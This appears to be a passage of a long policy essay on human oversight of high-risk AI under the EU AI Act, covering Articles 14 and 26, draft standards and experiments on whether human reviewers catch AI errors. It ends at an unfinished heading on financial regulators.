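Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. When technically feasible, the provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the officer has entered a first opinion. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second officer's review of every refusal above €50,000. The Act allows either approach or both, and sets no express limit on how much of the work the provider may leave to the deployer.

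Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
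- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The word "enabled" means that a provider has to make these abilities available, but the paragraph does not oblige anyone to use them. This matters most for automation bias, because an officer can be aware of the tendency, and even describe it correctly in a training quiz, while still accepting whatever is on the screen. Experiments would have to show whether awareness reduces the bias, but Article 14 applies either way.

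### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5, which contains the only number in Article 14, covers remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

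The word "separately" is important. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If two reviewers judge independently, both will confirm about one false match in a hundred. If one sees the other's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten, although the log shows two names. In practice, even reviewers who judge separately would reduce errors by less than this calculation suggests, because a face that fools one person will tend to fool another.

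An auditor can at least check that the reviews took place. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who took part in the verification.

The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in a country. The exception applies only where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Even when it applies, Article 26 forbids police who run such a system on recorded footage to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output. One officer's look at the match might satisfy this requirement, depending on how strictly a court reads "solely", a word whose meaning was also at issue in the data protection cases.

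### What the deployer must add

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The inspector at the bank could test an officer's competence with sample cases, look up the training records, and check the software permissions and the bank's rules to see whether the officer has authority. "Support" is harder to inspect, because the Act doesn't specify whether it means time, colleagues, technical advice or protection from a manager who dislikes overrides.

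The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell the people affected that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Employers must inform their workers before using such a system on them.

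The Act treats a financial institution's duty to monitor as fulfilled if the institution complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law, so an auditor may have to look for the evidence in files that are not about AI. This rule does not cover the duty to assign competent overseers. Under Article 27, a bank must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a credit scoring system, describe how it will implement human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. An auditor can then compare the written description with what the officers do.

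The provider's instructions largely determine how specific the deployer's duty is. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system accordingly. If the instructions call for a bank officer to review every refusal before the letter goes out, the bank has to arrange that. If they only recommend "suitable human review", the bank must still appoint competent people, but what those people have to do is much less clear.

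### What can fall between provider and deployer

The Act requires the provider to enable oversight and the deployer to staff it, but some of what an overseer needs, most obviously time, is not clearly the responsibility of either. Suppose a bank uses a tool that recommends 240 refusals a day, and the provider designed the review screen for five-minute reviews. Proper review would take 20 hours a day, or about three officers working seven hours each, but the bank assigns one. The provider has enabled oversight, and the officer may be competent, trained and fully authorised, but has only 1 minute 45 seconds per case.

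Whether the bank has broken the law depends on whether "necessary support" includes enough time. A court might well decide that it does, since authority to override is of little use to someone who doesn't have time to read the file. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's measures, and the bank would rely on that.

It is also unclear who must find out whether oversight works at the bank. The supplier has to monitor its product after sale, and the bank has to monitor the system using the instructions. Neither duty expressly includes counting the wrong scores that officers accept, so both companies can meet their monitoring duties without knowing that number unless the instructions require the bank to collect it.

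A third difficulty comes from changes the deployer makes. If the bank substantially modifies the tool, Article 25 makes the bank the provider, with all the duties of Article 14. A smaller change may not make it the provider, particularly if the supplier foresaw the change in its original assessment. For example, if the bank raises the score below which the tool recommends refusal, the officers' workload could quickly double, and the supplier might never learn of the change.

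Neither article places a duty on the individual officer, because the Act addresses organisations. This is probably fair, since she did not choose the screen or the staffing. The bank can still blame her internally, which is how Elish's "moral crumple zone" arises.

### Dates and changes after July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Guides written before the summer of 2026 therefore give outdated dates for these duties.

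| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as lending, hiring and remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, with exceptions for some products |
| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
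| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The rule on older systems could exempt many systems. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the market. If the bank's supplier sells one copy of its scoring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a private bank buying a copy in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 either. A significant change in design ends the exemption. Software changes often, but the provider has a reason to describe each update as minor.

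For products under Annex I, the regulation also lets the Commission limit the application of individual requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own legislation gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. It can't use this power to limit Article 26.

The amended Act no longer applies Article 14 directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it has to carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. A robot's manufacturer will therefore have to make human oversight possible, but the factory's duty to assign people to that oversight will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

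The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of the two oversight articles, Articles 14 and 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act in which the law firm marks every addition and deletion, has no marks in either article. Article 4, on AI literacy, is new throughout. The legislators replaced the duty to ensure literacy with a duty to support it, and specified that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

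This weakens the general duty on staff training, which already applies, but it should not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. Once Article 26 takes effect, the bank will have to show that the officers it assigns have the necessary competence, and a list of available courses will not be enough. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so deployers may eventually get an official interpretation of "support".

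### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3:2026 should give Article 14 its technical content. BSI, the British standards body, issued it for comment on 30 July 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The German standards body followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Once the standard is harmonised, providers who follow it would have a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 14 it covers.

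Anyone who cites EN 18229-1 as the oversight standard is probably relying on an old plan. In February 2026 the German engineering association VDE still expected EN 18229-1 to cover oversight (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). In March the Serbian standards institute registered a new third part on "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By August the third part's title mentioned only human oversight, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists the first part as "Logging".

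DIN, the German standards institute, publishes the table of contents of prEN 18229-3 in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells the full draft from €105.20. BSI invites visitors to its website to read and comment on the draft. The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires, so the explanations and bank examples below are interpretations based on the headings.

Under the draft, a provider would first identify risk scenarios, meaning ways the system could cause harm, and then a reaction timeframe for them. The timeframe is presumably how long a person has to act before the harm occurs. If the scoring tool produces a refusal at 10 a.m. and the letter goes out at 6 p.m., an officer has eight hours. The user of an insulin pump that releases a wrong dose may have only seconds.

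One clause deals with cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with the emergency brake. How strict this clause is matters a great deal, because it might require the provider to prove the infeasibility and install an automatic safeguard instead, or it might only require a paragraph in the technical file. Another clause covers "overload and conflict". The single officer with 240 refusals is an example of overload. If the clause requires the provider to state how many cases one person can handle, the bank could get that figure from the instructions for use. "Conflict" might refer to competing tasks or to disagreement between overseers. A further clause covers the review of oversight assignments.

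The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review.** Someone examines outputs afterwards, for example a sample of last week's refusals. This can reveal a pattern that individual cases hide, but it helps the affected applicant only if the bank can still undo the harm.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system calls a person when something looks wrong, such as an application unlike any in its training data. This saves attention, though a system that is confidently mistaken may raise no alert.
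- **Continuous monitoring.** Someone watches the system as it runs, as an operator in a control room does. It allows the quickest response and depends most heavily on a person staying alert.

A separate group of clauses covers measures that the deployer carries out. It includes conditions for relying on these measures, their documentation, and "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. These clauses could limit how much a provider may leave to its customer, which Article 14 does not do. But they would bind the bank only indirectly, because BSI says the document primarily covers organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

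The draft has separate requirements for four kinds of intervention. At the bank, these would be different functions of the software, even though people would call most of them "override" in everyday speech. An officer disregards the score by deciding the application without it. She overrides it by replacing "refuse" with "approve". She reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already taken effect, which means withdrawing the letter and reopening the file. The fourth requirement covers the transition to a safe state when someone stops the tool. A supplier might easily build an override button and forget reversal, and an officer who discovered a mistake after the refusal letters went out would then have no way to undo it.

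For remote biometric identification, the draft includes a clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches. Another clause covers mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, which directly addresses the problem of a reviewer who always agrees with a colleague.

### Whether the draft makes Article 14 testable

Langer and colleagues point out that it is hard for any such standard to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough. The table compares the vaguest words in Article 14 with the closest headings in the draft.

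| Wording in Article 14 | Closest headings in the draft | Does it look testable? |
|---|---|---|
| "effectively" overseen | Reaction timeframe; selection of measures; testing for automation bias | Partly: an auditor can time reactions, but no heading mentions a rate of errors caught |
| "commensurate" with the risks | Risk scenarios; selection and documentation of measures | As a written justification |
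| "properly" understand | Training material for overseers | Doubtful: no heading mentions testing their understanding |
| "remain aware" of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for it | Apparently, though the headings give no pass mark |
| "correctly" interpret the output | Support for interpreting outputs | The tools, yes; the overseer's reading of them, perhaps not |
| "as appropriate and proportionate" | Selection and documentation of measures | Only the reasons, and not whether they are good ones |

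The draft helps most with the word "effectively." Once a provider has set a reaction timeframe, an auditor can run a trial to check whether people act within it. But effective oversight also depends on how many wrong outputs people catch, since an officer can respond to every case within a minute and still approve every mistake. If the draft covers this anywhere, it is probably in the clause on testing for automation bias. DIN's page numbers suggest that this clause is brief. The clauses on awareness and on testing both start on page 21, as does the next topic, so together they take up less than a page. That is enough room to require a test, but probably not to describe one in detail for lending, hiring and medicine.

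The draft standard seems to do least to make the word "properly" testable. An auditor can read the training material a provider supplies, but an officer may receive an excellent manual and still not understand the system. The draft has a clause on the competence of reviewers for remote biometric identification, but no heading indicates an equivalent for other systems. The committee may have left the matter to Article 26, which makes the deployer responsible for competence. If so, a standard for providers will never make the word fully testable.

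Standards may be unable to define "as appropriate" precisely, and perhaps they shouldn't. A hospital's spam filter and the tool that allocates its intensive care beds need different oversight, and a single numerical requirement would be wrong for at least one of them. At most, a standard can require the provider to record why it chose some measures and left out others, so that an auditor can challenge the reasoning.

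### A concrete version from Spain

Until the standard is finished, companies can turn to a non-binding guideline on Article 14 by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. AESIA developed it in a pilot project with companies and prospective authorities, and last revised it in December 2025. The guideline too names prEN 18229-1 as the coming standard. It works through two invented examples, a system that proposes amounts of public aid for families and one that proposes insulin doses to a doctor.

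Its most useful idea for an auditor is a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as a dose that does not fit the patient's condition or an aid payment that does not fit a family's income. The doctor or official should notice the error, mark it and enter the right answer. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and in staff training, then analyses the responses to judge whether its staff can supervise the system. Unlike a signed statement that staff have heard of automation bias, these responses are direct evidence about it.

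AESIA allows forced errors only in test environments, because in live use an invented error could turn into a real one. This restriction is sensible for insulin dosing, but the risk seems easier to manage for loans, where the bank could hold back the decision letter until someone had removed the false case. Test environments may also give a misleading picture of oversight, because staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

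AESIA's guideline also usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It advises caution about letting the system act first and having a person correct it later, because the damage to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. The draft standard may be more permissive, since it lists retrospective review as a separate category. If the bank followed AESIA's advice, an officer would approve every refusal before the bank issued it. The guideline gives no formula for how many officers this would take.

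Whatever the level of human involvement, AESIA expects a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan so that the organisation can keep working without it. It also expects the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did, so an auditor could count how often the two differed. Staff training should end with an assessment, which goes beyond what the amended Article 4 requires.

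The weakest part of the guideline is the list of 32 documents that AESIA suggests companies prepare. Twenty-four cover whether the requirements in other articles, such as those on data or cybersecurity, have their own specifications, manuals and monitoring screens. Only one concerns forced errors, and it is a manual describing the function. None records how many errors the staff caught. A company could prepare all 32 documents and still have no evidence that its overseers notice errors, even though the guideline includes a method for getting it.

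### International standards on oversight

Companies outside the EU, and many inside it, will be more familiar with documents from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Three of these documents come up in discussions of oversight, but none serves the same purpose as prEN 18229-3.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, does not establish that anyone can oversee a given system, but companies that hold one will not have to start over for the European quality management standard. The Greek standards body ELOT's copy of the draft European standard, *prEN 18286*, mentions an annex that shows which of its clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001.

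ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is closest in subject to the Act's oversight duty, but it cannot give a presumption of conformity because it contains only guidance. It had reached the draft international standard stage by late 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers how an operator can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to someone else, and what resources the handover uses. This is useful for engineering the stop function. But ISO and IEC define a system as controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene, so a system that only another computer can stop may qualify, whereas Article 14 requires that people be able to stop it. AESIA's guideline still lists this specification and ISO/IEC 42001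 as unfinished, although ISO and IEC had published both more than a year before the guideline's last revision.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Presumption of conformity with Article 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Oversight of an AI system | Draft; German comments closed 7 October 2026 | Possible, if the Commission cites the final text |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in an organisation | Published 2023 | No |
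| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on oversight | Issued as a draft; German comments closed 16 February 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published 2024 | No |

### Who should settle questions of rights

Some choices in an oversight standard are technical, such as how quickly a stop button must work, but others are decisions about people's access to housing and credit, and about who bears the consequences of mistakes. For example, to apply the clause on residual risk to credit scoring, someone has to decide how many reliable applicants a bank may wrongly refuse before its oversight counts as inadequate.

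Critics object that standards bodies have no mandate to decide what the oversight duty requires. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the real rule-making under the AI Act would arguably happen in standardisation. CEN and CENELEC are unelected private associations. A large software company can send an expert to years of committee meetings much more easily than a tenants' group can, and an expert in software testing may have no training in discrimination law. The work also began while the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already included human oversight.

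The introduction to the committee's draft quality management standard describes rights as universal legal guarantees and refers companies to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But an introduction imposes no duties, so whether this helps an applicant depends on what the standard's requirements oblige a provider to do.

Defenders of the system reply that the standards do not replace the law. Parliament and the Council decided that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems, the Commission decides whether a standard is good enough to cite, and the courts make the final decision on what Article 14 means. A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way. The process is also more open than its reputation suggests. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that any stakeholder in a country with a CEN-CENELEC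 member can comment on a draft during the public enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. Without a standard, each company would choose its own meaning of "effective", which would be even less democratic.

The last of these points is strong, but the one about openness is less convincing. A tenants' group that wants to comment must learn that the draft exists, obtain the text and understand it, all within about two months. BSI's page for the oversight standard shows four comments, although people can also comment by email or through other countries. ETUC reports that the committee's new calendar strictly limits the time for resolving comments, which may bring the standard out sooner but leaves less room for a fundamental objection. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, but access to a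 finished standard comes too late for anyone who wanted to change the draft.

Standards are voluntary, but that does little to answer the objection. Following a standard shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, so most providers will probably follow it, and any threshold in it would become the usual one in practice. The objection is therefore convincing for thresholds of acceptable harm, but much less so for the design of an override function or a method for measuring reaction times. The committee could define how to measure missed errors, while a public body decides how many are too many. The Act's procedure for "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are lacking, could be used for this.

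## Whether human overseers catch the errors

Laws that require a person to oversee an AI system are based on the assumption that this person will reduce the harm the system does. But a loan officer, for example, may fail to correct a scoring tool's mistakes, so that the bank pays for a review that changes nothing. She may also overturn correct scores, adding new mistakes. Researchers have observed both problems, as well as cases in which people and AI did better together than either did alone. The bank therefore has to measure whether its particular arrangement helps.

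### How to tell whether oversight works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in a way that makes the assumption testable. The paper came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and its 20 authors work in fields from computing and psychology to law. Here too, overseers are people an organisation has assigned to monitor a system and intervene, but the definition adds that oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

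Likelihood and severity are also the two parts of "risk" in the AI Act, so the definition fits the law well. But it is demanding because "lowers" implies a comparison. To find out whether its officers reduce wrongful refusals, the bank has to know how many there would have been without them. It cannot work that out from the number of completed reviews or overrides.

The Dagstuhl paper distinguishes three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, officers assess applications by hand when the tool goes down. Error detection means noticing a bad output from a system that seems to be working and deciding whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that the person and system together outperform either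 one alone.

Handover depends on skills that fade without use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a machine takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice and leaves them the emergencies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a possible case in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the figure for examinations done without the AI was 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

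Error detection and synergy differ less than they seem to. If the scoring tool is more accurate than the officer, any review that leaves fewer errors than the tool alone also leaves fewer than the officer alone would. Effective oversight therefore comes closer to requiring synergy as the tool improves, although Article 14 never mentions synergy.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer. According to the summary in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), a person is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

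Causal power is the means to change what happens. A bank officer has little of it if a manager must sign each override, and none over a refusal letter that went out before the officer saw the file. Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise a risk and deal with it. An officer who sees only a score can't tell whether it is wrong, however diligent they are.

Self-control means the overseer is in charge of her own conduct, which she may not be if exhausted or drunk. Fitting intentions means she is motivated to do the job properly. A bonus for files closed per hour gives an officer a reason to agree with the tool, because agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires a written explanation.

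All four conditions are necessary, so a bank can spend heavily on one and gain nothing if another is missing. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have "competence, training and authority", which roughly covers causal power and epistemic access. It covers tiredness and poor motivation only if the "support" it also requires includes overseers' working hours and incentives.

Overseers' motivation may be harder to sustain than lawmakers expect. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science checked an AI model's grading of student answers. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, answers where they expected the AI to go wrong, and answers that were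 easy and enjoyable to grade. The last preference is a little worrying, because those answers are not necessarily the ones the AI graded wrongly. However, these were small design workshops, and they don't show what share of the errors participants caught.

### Counting the errors a reviewer adds

Signal detection theory separates the two kinds of mistake a reviewer can make. When an output is wrong, she either catches the error (a hit) or misses it. When an output is correct, she either leaves it alone or reverses it (a false alarm).

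Suppose the tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so she corrects 30 and misses 20. She also reverses 4 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which creates 38 new errors. The bank ends up with 58 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the outputs. She would still look good in most management reports, because she caught most of the tool's mistakes and her 68 overrides, more than half of them wrong, would look like evidence of independent judgment.

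To find the break-even point, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she reverses. Without review, the error rate is p. With review, it is the missed errors plus the new ones:

(1 − h)·p + f·(1 − p)

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than p. Subtracting p from both sides and rearranging gives

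f < h·p / (1 − p)

In the example, the limit is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent, and the reviewer's 4 per cent is above it.

The limit tightens as the tool improves. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong and she still caught 60 per cent of them, she could reverse at most six of the 990 correct ones, or about 0.6 per cent, without adding more errors than she removed. She would probably catch fewer than 60 per cent, because people more often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

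Telling staff to be more suspicious in response to these figures can make matters worse. A reviewer's results depend on her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and on her criterion, meaning how much doubt she needs before she overrides. An instruction to be suspicious changes only the criterion. The table shows the results when the reviewer in the example changes her criterion but not her sensitivity. It uses the standard model, in which her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

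| Reviewer's criterion | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Correct outputs reversed (of 950) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides only when very sure | 19 (37%) | 10 (1%) | 41 |
| Overrides when fairly sure | 24 (48%) | 19 (2%) | 45 |
| As in the example | 30 (60%) | 38 (4%) | 58 |
| Suspicious of everything | 40 (80%) | 114 (12%) | 124 |

The reviewer does the most good when she catches little more than a third of the tool's mistakes. Changing her criterion cannot reduce the errors much below 41. To go lower, she needs more sensitivity, which might come from a fuller file, more time or better training. An auditor who counted only the wrong outputs caught would rank the most harmful row of the table as the best. A trial that slips known errors into the queue therefore also has to record what the reviewer does with outputs that were already correct.

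So far the calculation has treated all errors as equally bad. If leaving a wrong output in place does k times as much harm as reversing a correct one, the condition becomes

f < k·h·p / (1 − p)

With k at 5, the limit rises to about 16 per cent. If each wrongful reversal counts as one unit of harm, the reviewer in the example then cuts total harm from 250 units to 138, even though she increases the number of errors. With k at one half, the limit falls to 1.6 per cent. When a doctor checks brain scans for bleeding, k may well be high, because a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm usually leads to another test.

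In lending, people will disagree about k, because a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant, while a bad loan also costs the bank money. A bank that sets k by its own losses will prefer officers who rarely override. The AI Act requires oversight to protect people's health, safety and rights, so the bank's losses are the wrong basis for setting k, but the Act doesn't specify a value.

The formula also assumes that whoever catches an error replaces it with the right answer. This is always true when the only options are approve and refuse, but a doctor who notices a wrong insulin dose may enter another wrong dose.

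### What experiments have found

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a legal and economic model of liability for failed oversight, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears on MRI scans with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. Bauer sees this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

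The study's other results make the figure less alarming. The original paper, *Artificial Intelligence Suppression as a Strategy to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Automation Bias* (2023) by Wang and colleagues, reports that the AI raised average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Per 1,000 diagnoses, errors fell from 128 to 36, and automation bias accounts for about 16 of those 36. The AI therefore prevented far more mistakes than it caused. However, the study can't settle whether oversight works, because that requires comparing AI-assisted clinicians with the AI alone, and the study compared them with unassisted clinicians.

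The JRC's experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what the AI Act requires of an overseer. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair version, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

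The result is hard to dismiss because the participants had relevant jobs and did a task like the bank's. Part of the explanation may be that discrimination is often invisible in a single case. An officer who sees one refused woman cannot know that the tool would have accepted a man with the same finances, though someone who compares a month's decisions might notice the difference. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review aggregated data over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system.

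Trials with language models have tested whether training protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly left a good deal of bias in place. Telling staff about automation bias is therefore unlikely to be enough as an oversight policy.

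In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors make difficult decisions about patient care. Among 92 doctors, those with access to the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources. But they did no better than the model alone, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on its performance.

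*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The losses came mostly in tasks that required choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

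The pooled experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human reviewers now lower accuracy in more decisions than they did then. It may not hold everywhere, because most of those experiments had people take advice from an AI rather than watch it for failures. An overseer who intervenes once a month, when the system breaks down completely, could be very valuable without changing the average over ordinary cases.

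### Green's argument against oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, drew a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are unable to do what these policies ask, which is to judge an algorithm's outputs reliably and override the bad ones.
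2. A policy that relies on them therefore gives little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe, and so it legitimises systems that are too flawed or controversial to use otherwise.
3. It also shifts the blame. When something goes wrong, the official at the screen answers for it, although the agency and the vendor chose the system and designed the work.
4. Institutions should therefore carry the burden. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one for that decision at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should have a democratic say in whether to accept the justification.

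The first premise is too strong. The experiments support a weaker claim, roughly that people often fail at oversight and that good intentions do not fix this. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, treat cases where oversight is impossible as one of several scenarios, alongside cases where it fails because of poor design.

The second premise concerns politics, and laboratory experiments can't test it. It would be true if governments abandoned doubtful systems whenever they could no longer point to a human reviewer, but some might run the same systems without one. The AI Act offers partial protection because a provider can't use human review to excuse poor data or low accuracy. However, a bank can still reassure its customers that "a member of staff checks every decision" even if the check removes no errors.

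Green's argument about blame is better supported. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same problem, and Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

Green's conclusion is stronger than his first premise because it doesn't require overseers to fail everywhere. If they succeed in some settings and fail in others, it is reasonable to ask an institution which kind of setting it has before it starts using a system. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment covers a small part of this, but nobody has to approve the results before the bank starts using the system. One difficulty for Green is that institutional reviewers also read documents under time pressure, so a committee can approve justifications as automatically as an officer approves refusals.

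### Improving the reviewer's chances

Defenders of oversight duties reply that many failures come from bad working conditions, which organisations can change. Better interfaces are the most popular remedy, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit across their experiments from showing people either an explanation or the system's confidence. Withholding information may work better. Wang and colleagues identified a zone of AI results that were especially likely to mislead the clinicians, and estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that zone would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They calculated this from data they had already collected, so the approach still needs a trial.

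The Pakistani trial suggests that general lessons about AI are not enough. Training might work better if reviewers practised on the kinds of mistake their own tool makes and then learned which ones they had missed. AESIA's forced errors would let them do both. This practice could raise reviewers' sensitivity (how well they tell errors from correct outputs), whereas a warning mainly changes their criterion (how readily they judge an output to be wrong).

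A workload limit is easier to introduce and check. The participants who had 15 seconds per student answer could not have read the longer answers properly, however motivated they were. But extra time won't help an officer who sees only a score, because there is nothing more to read.

In theory, selective review looks the most promising. Suppose the bank can pick out 100 doubtful-looking outputs from the 1,000, for example because the applicant resembles few people in the training data, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. A reviewer with the same 60 per cent and 4 per cent rates now catches 18 errors and wrongly reverses about three of the 70 correct outputs. The bank is left with 35 errors, compared with 58 when she reviews everything, and she does a tenth of the work. This works because errors make up 30 per cent of the selected outputs, which raises the break-even rate for wrongful reversals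 from 3.2 to about 26 per cent.

But doubtful cases may be harder to judge, so the reviewer's rates could be worse on them. Nobody reviews the other 900 outputs, including the 20 where the tool was confident and wrong. The bank could estimate the number of these errors by checking a random sample, but most applicants in this group would get no human review unless they complained. AESIA's advice that a person validate each action in high-risk uses would rule out selective review, even where it leaves fewer people with a wrong decision. Error rates alone can't settle whether an applicant has a right to human review of her case or to the lowest chance of a mistake.

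### Why financial regulators doubt the human in the loop

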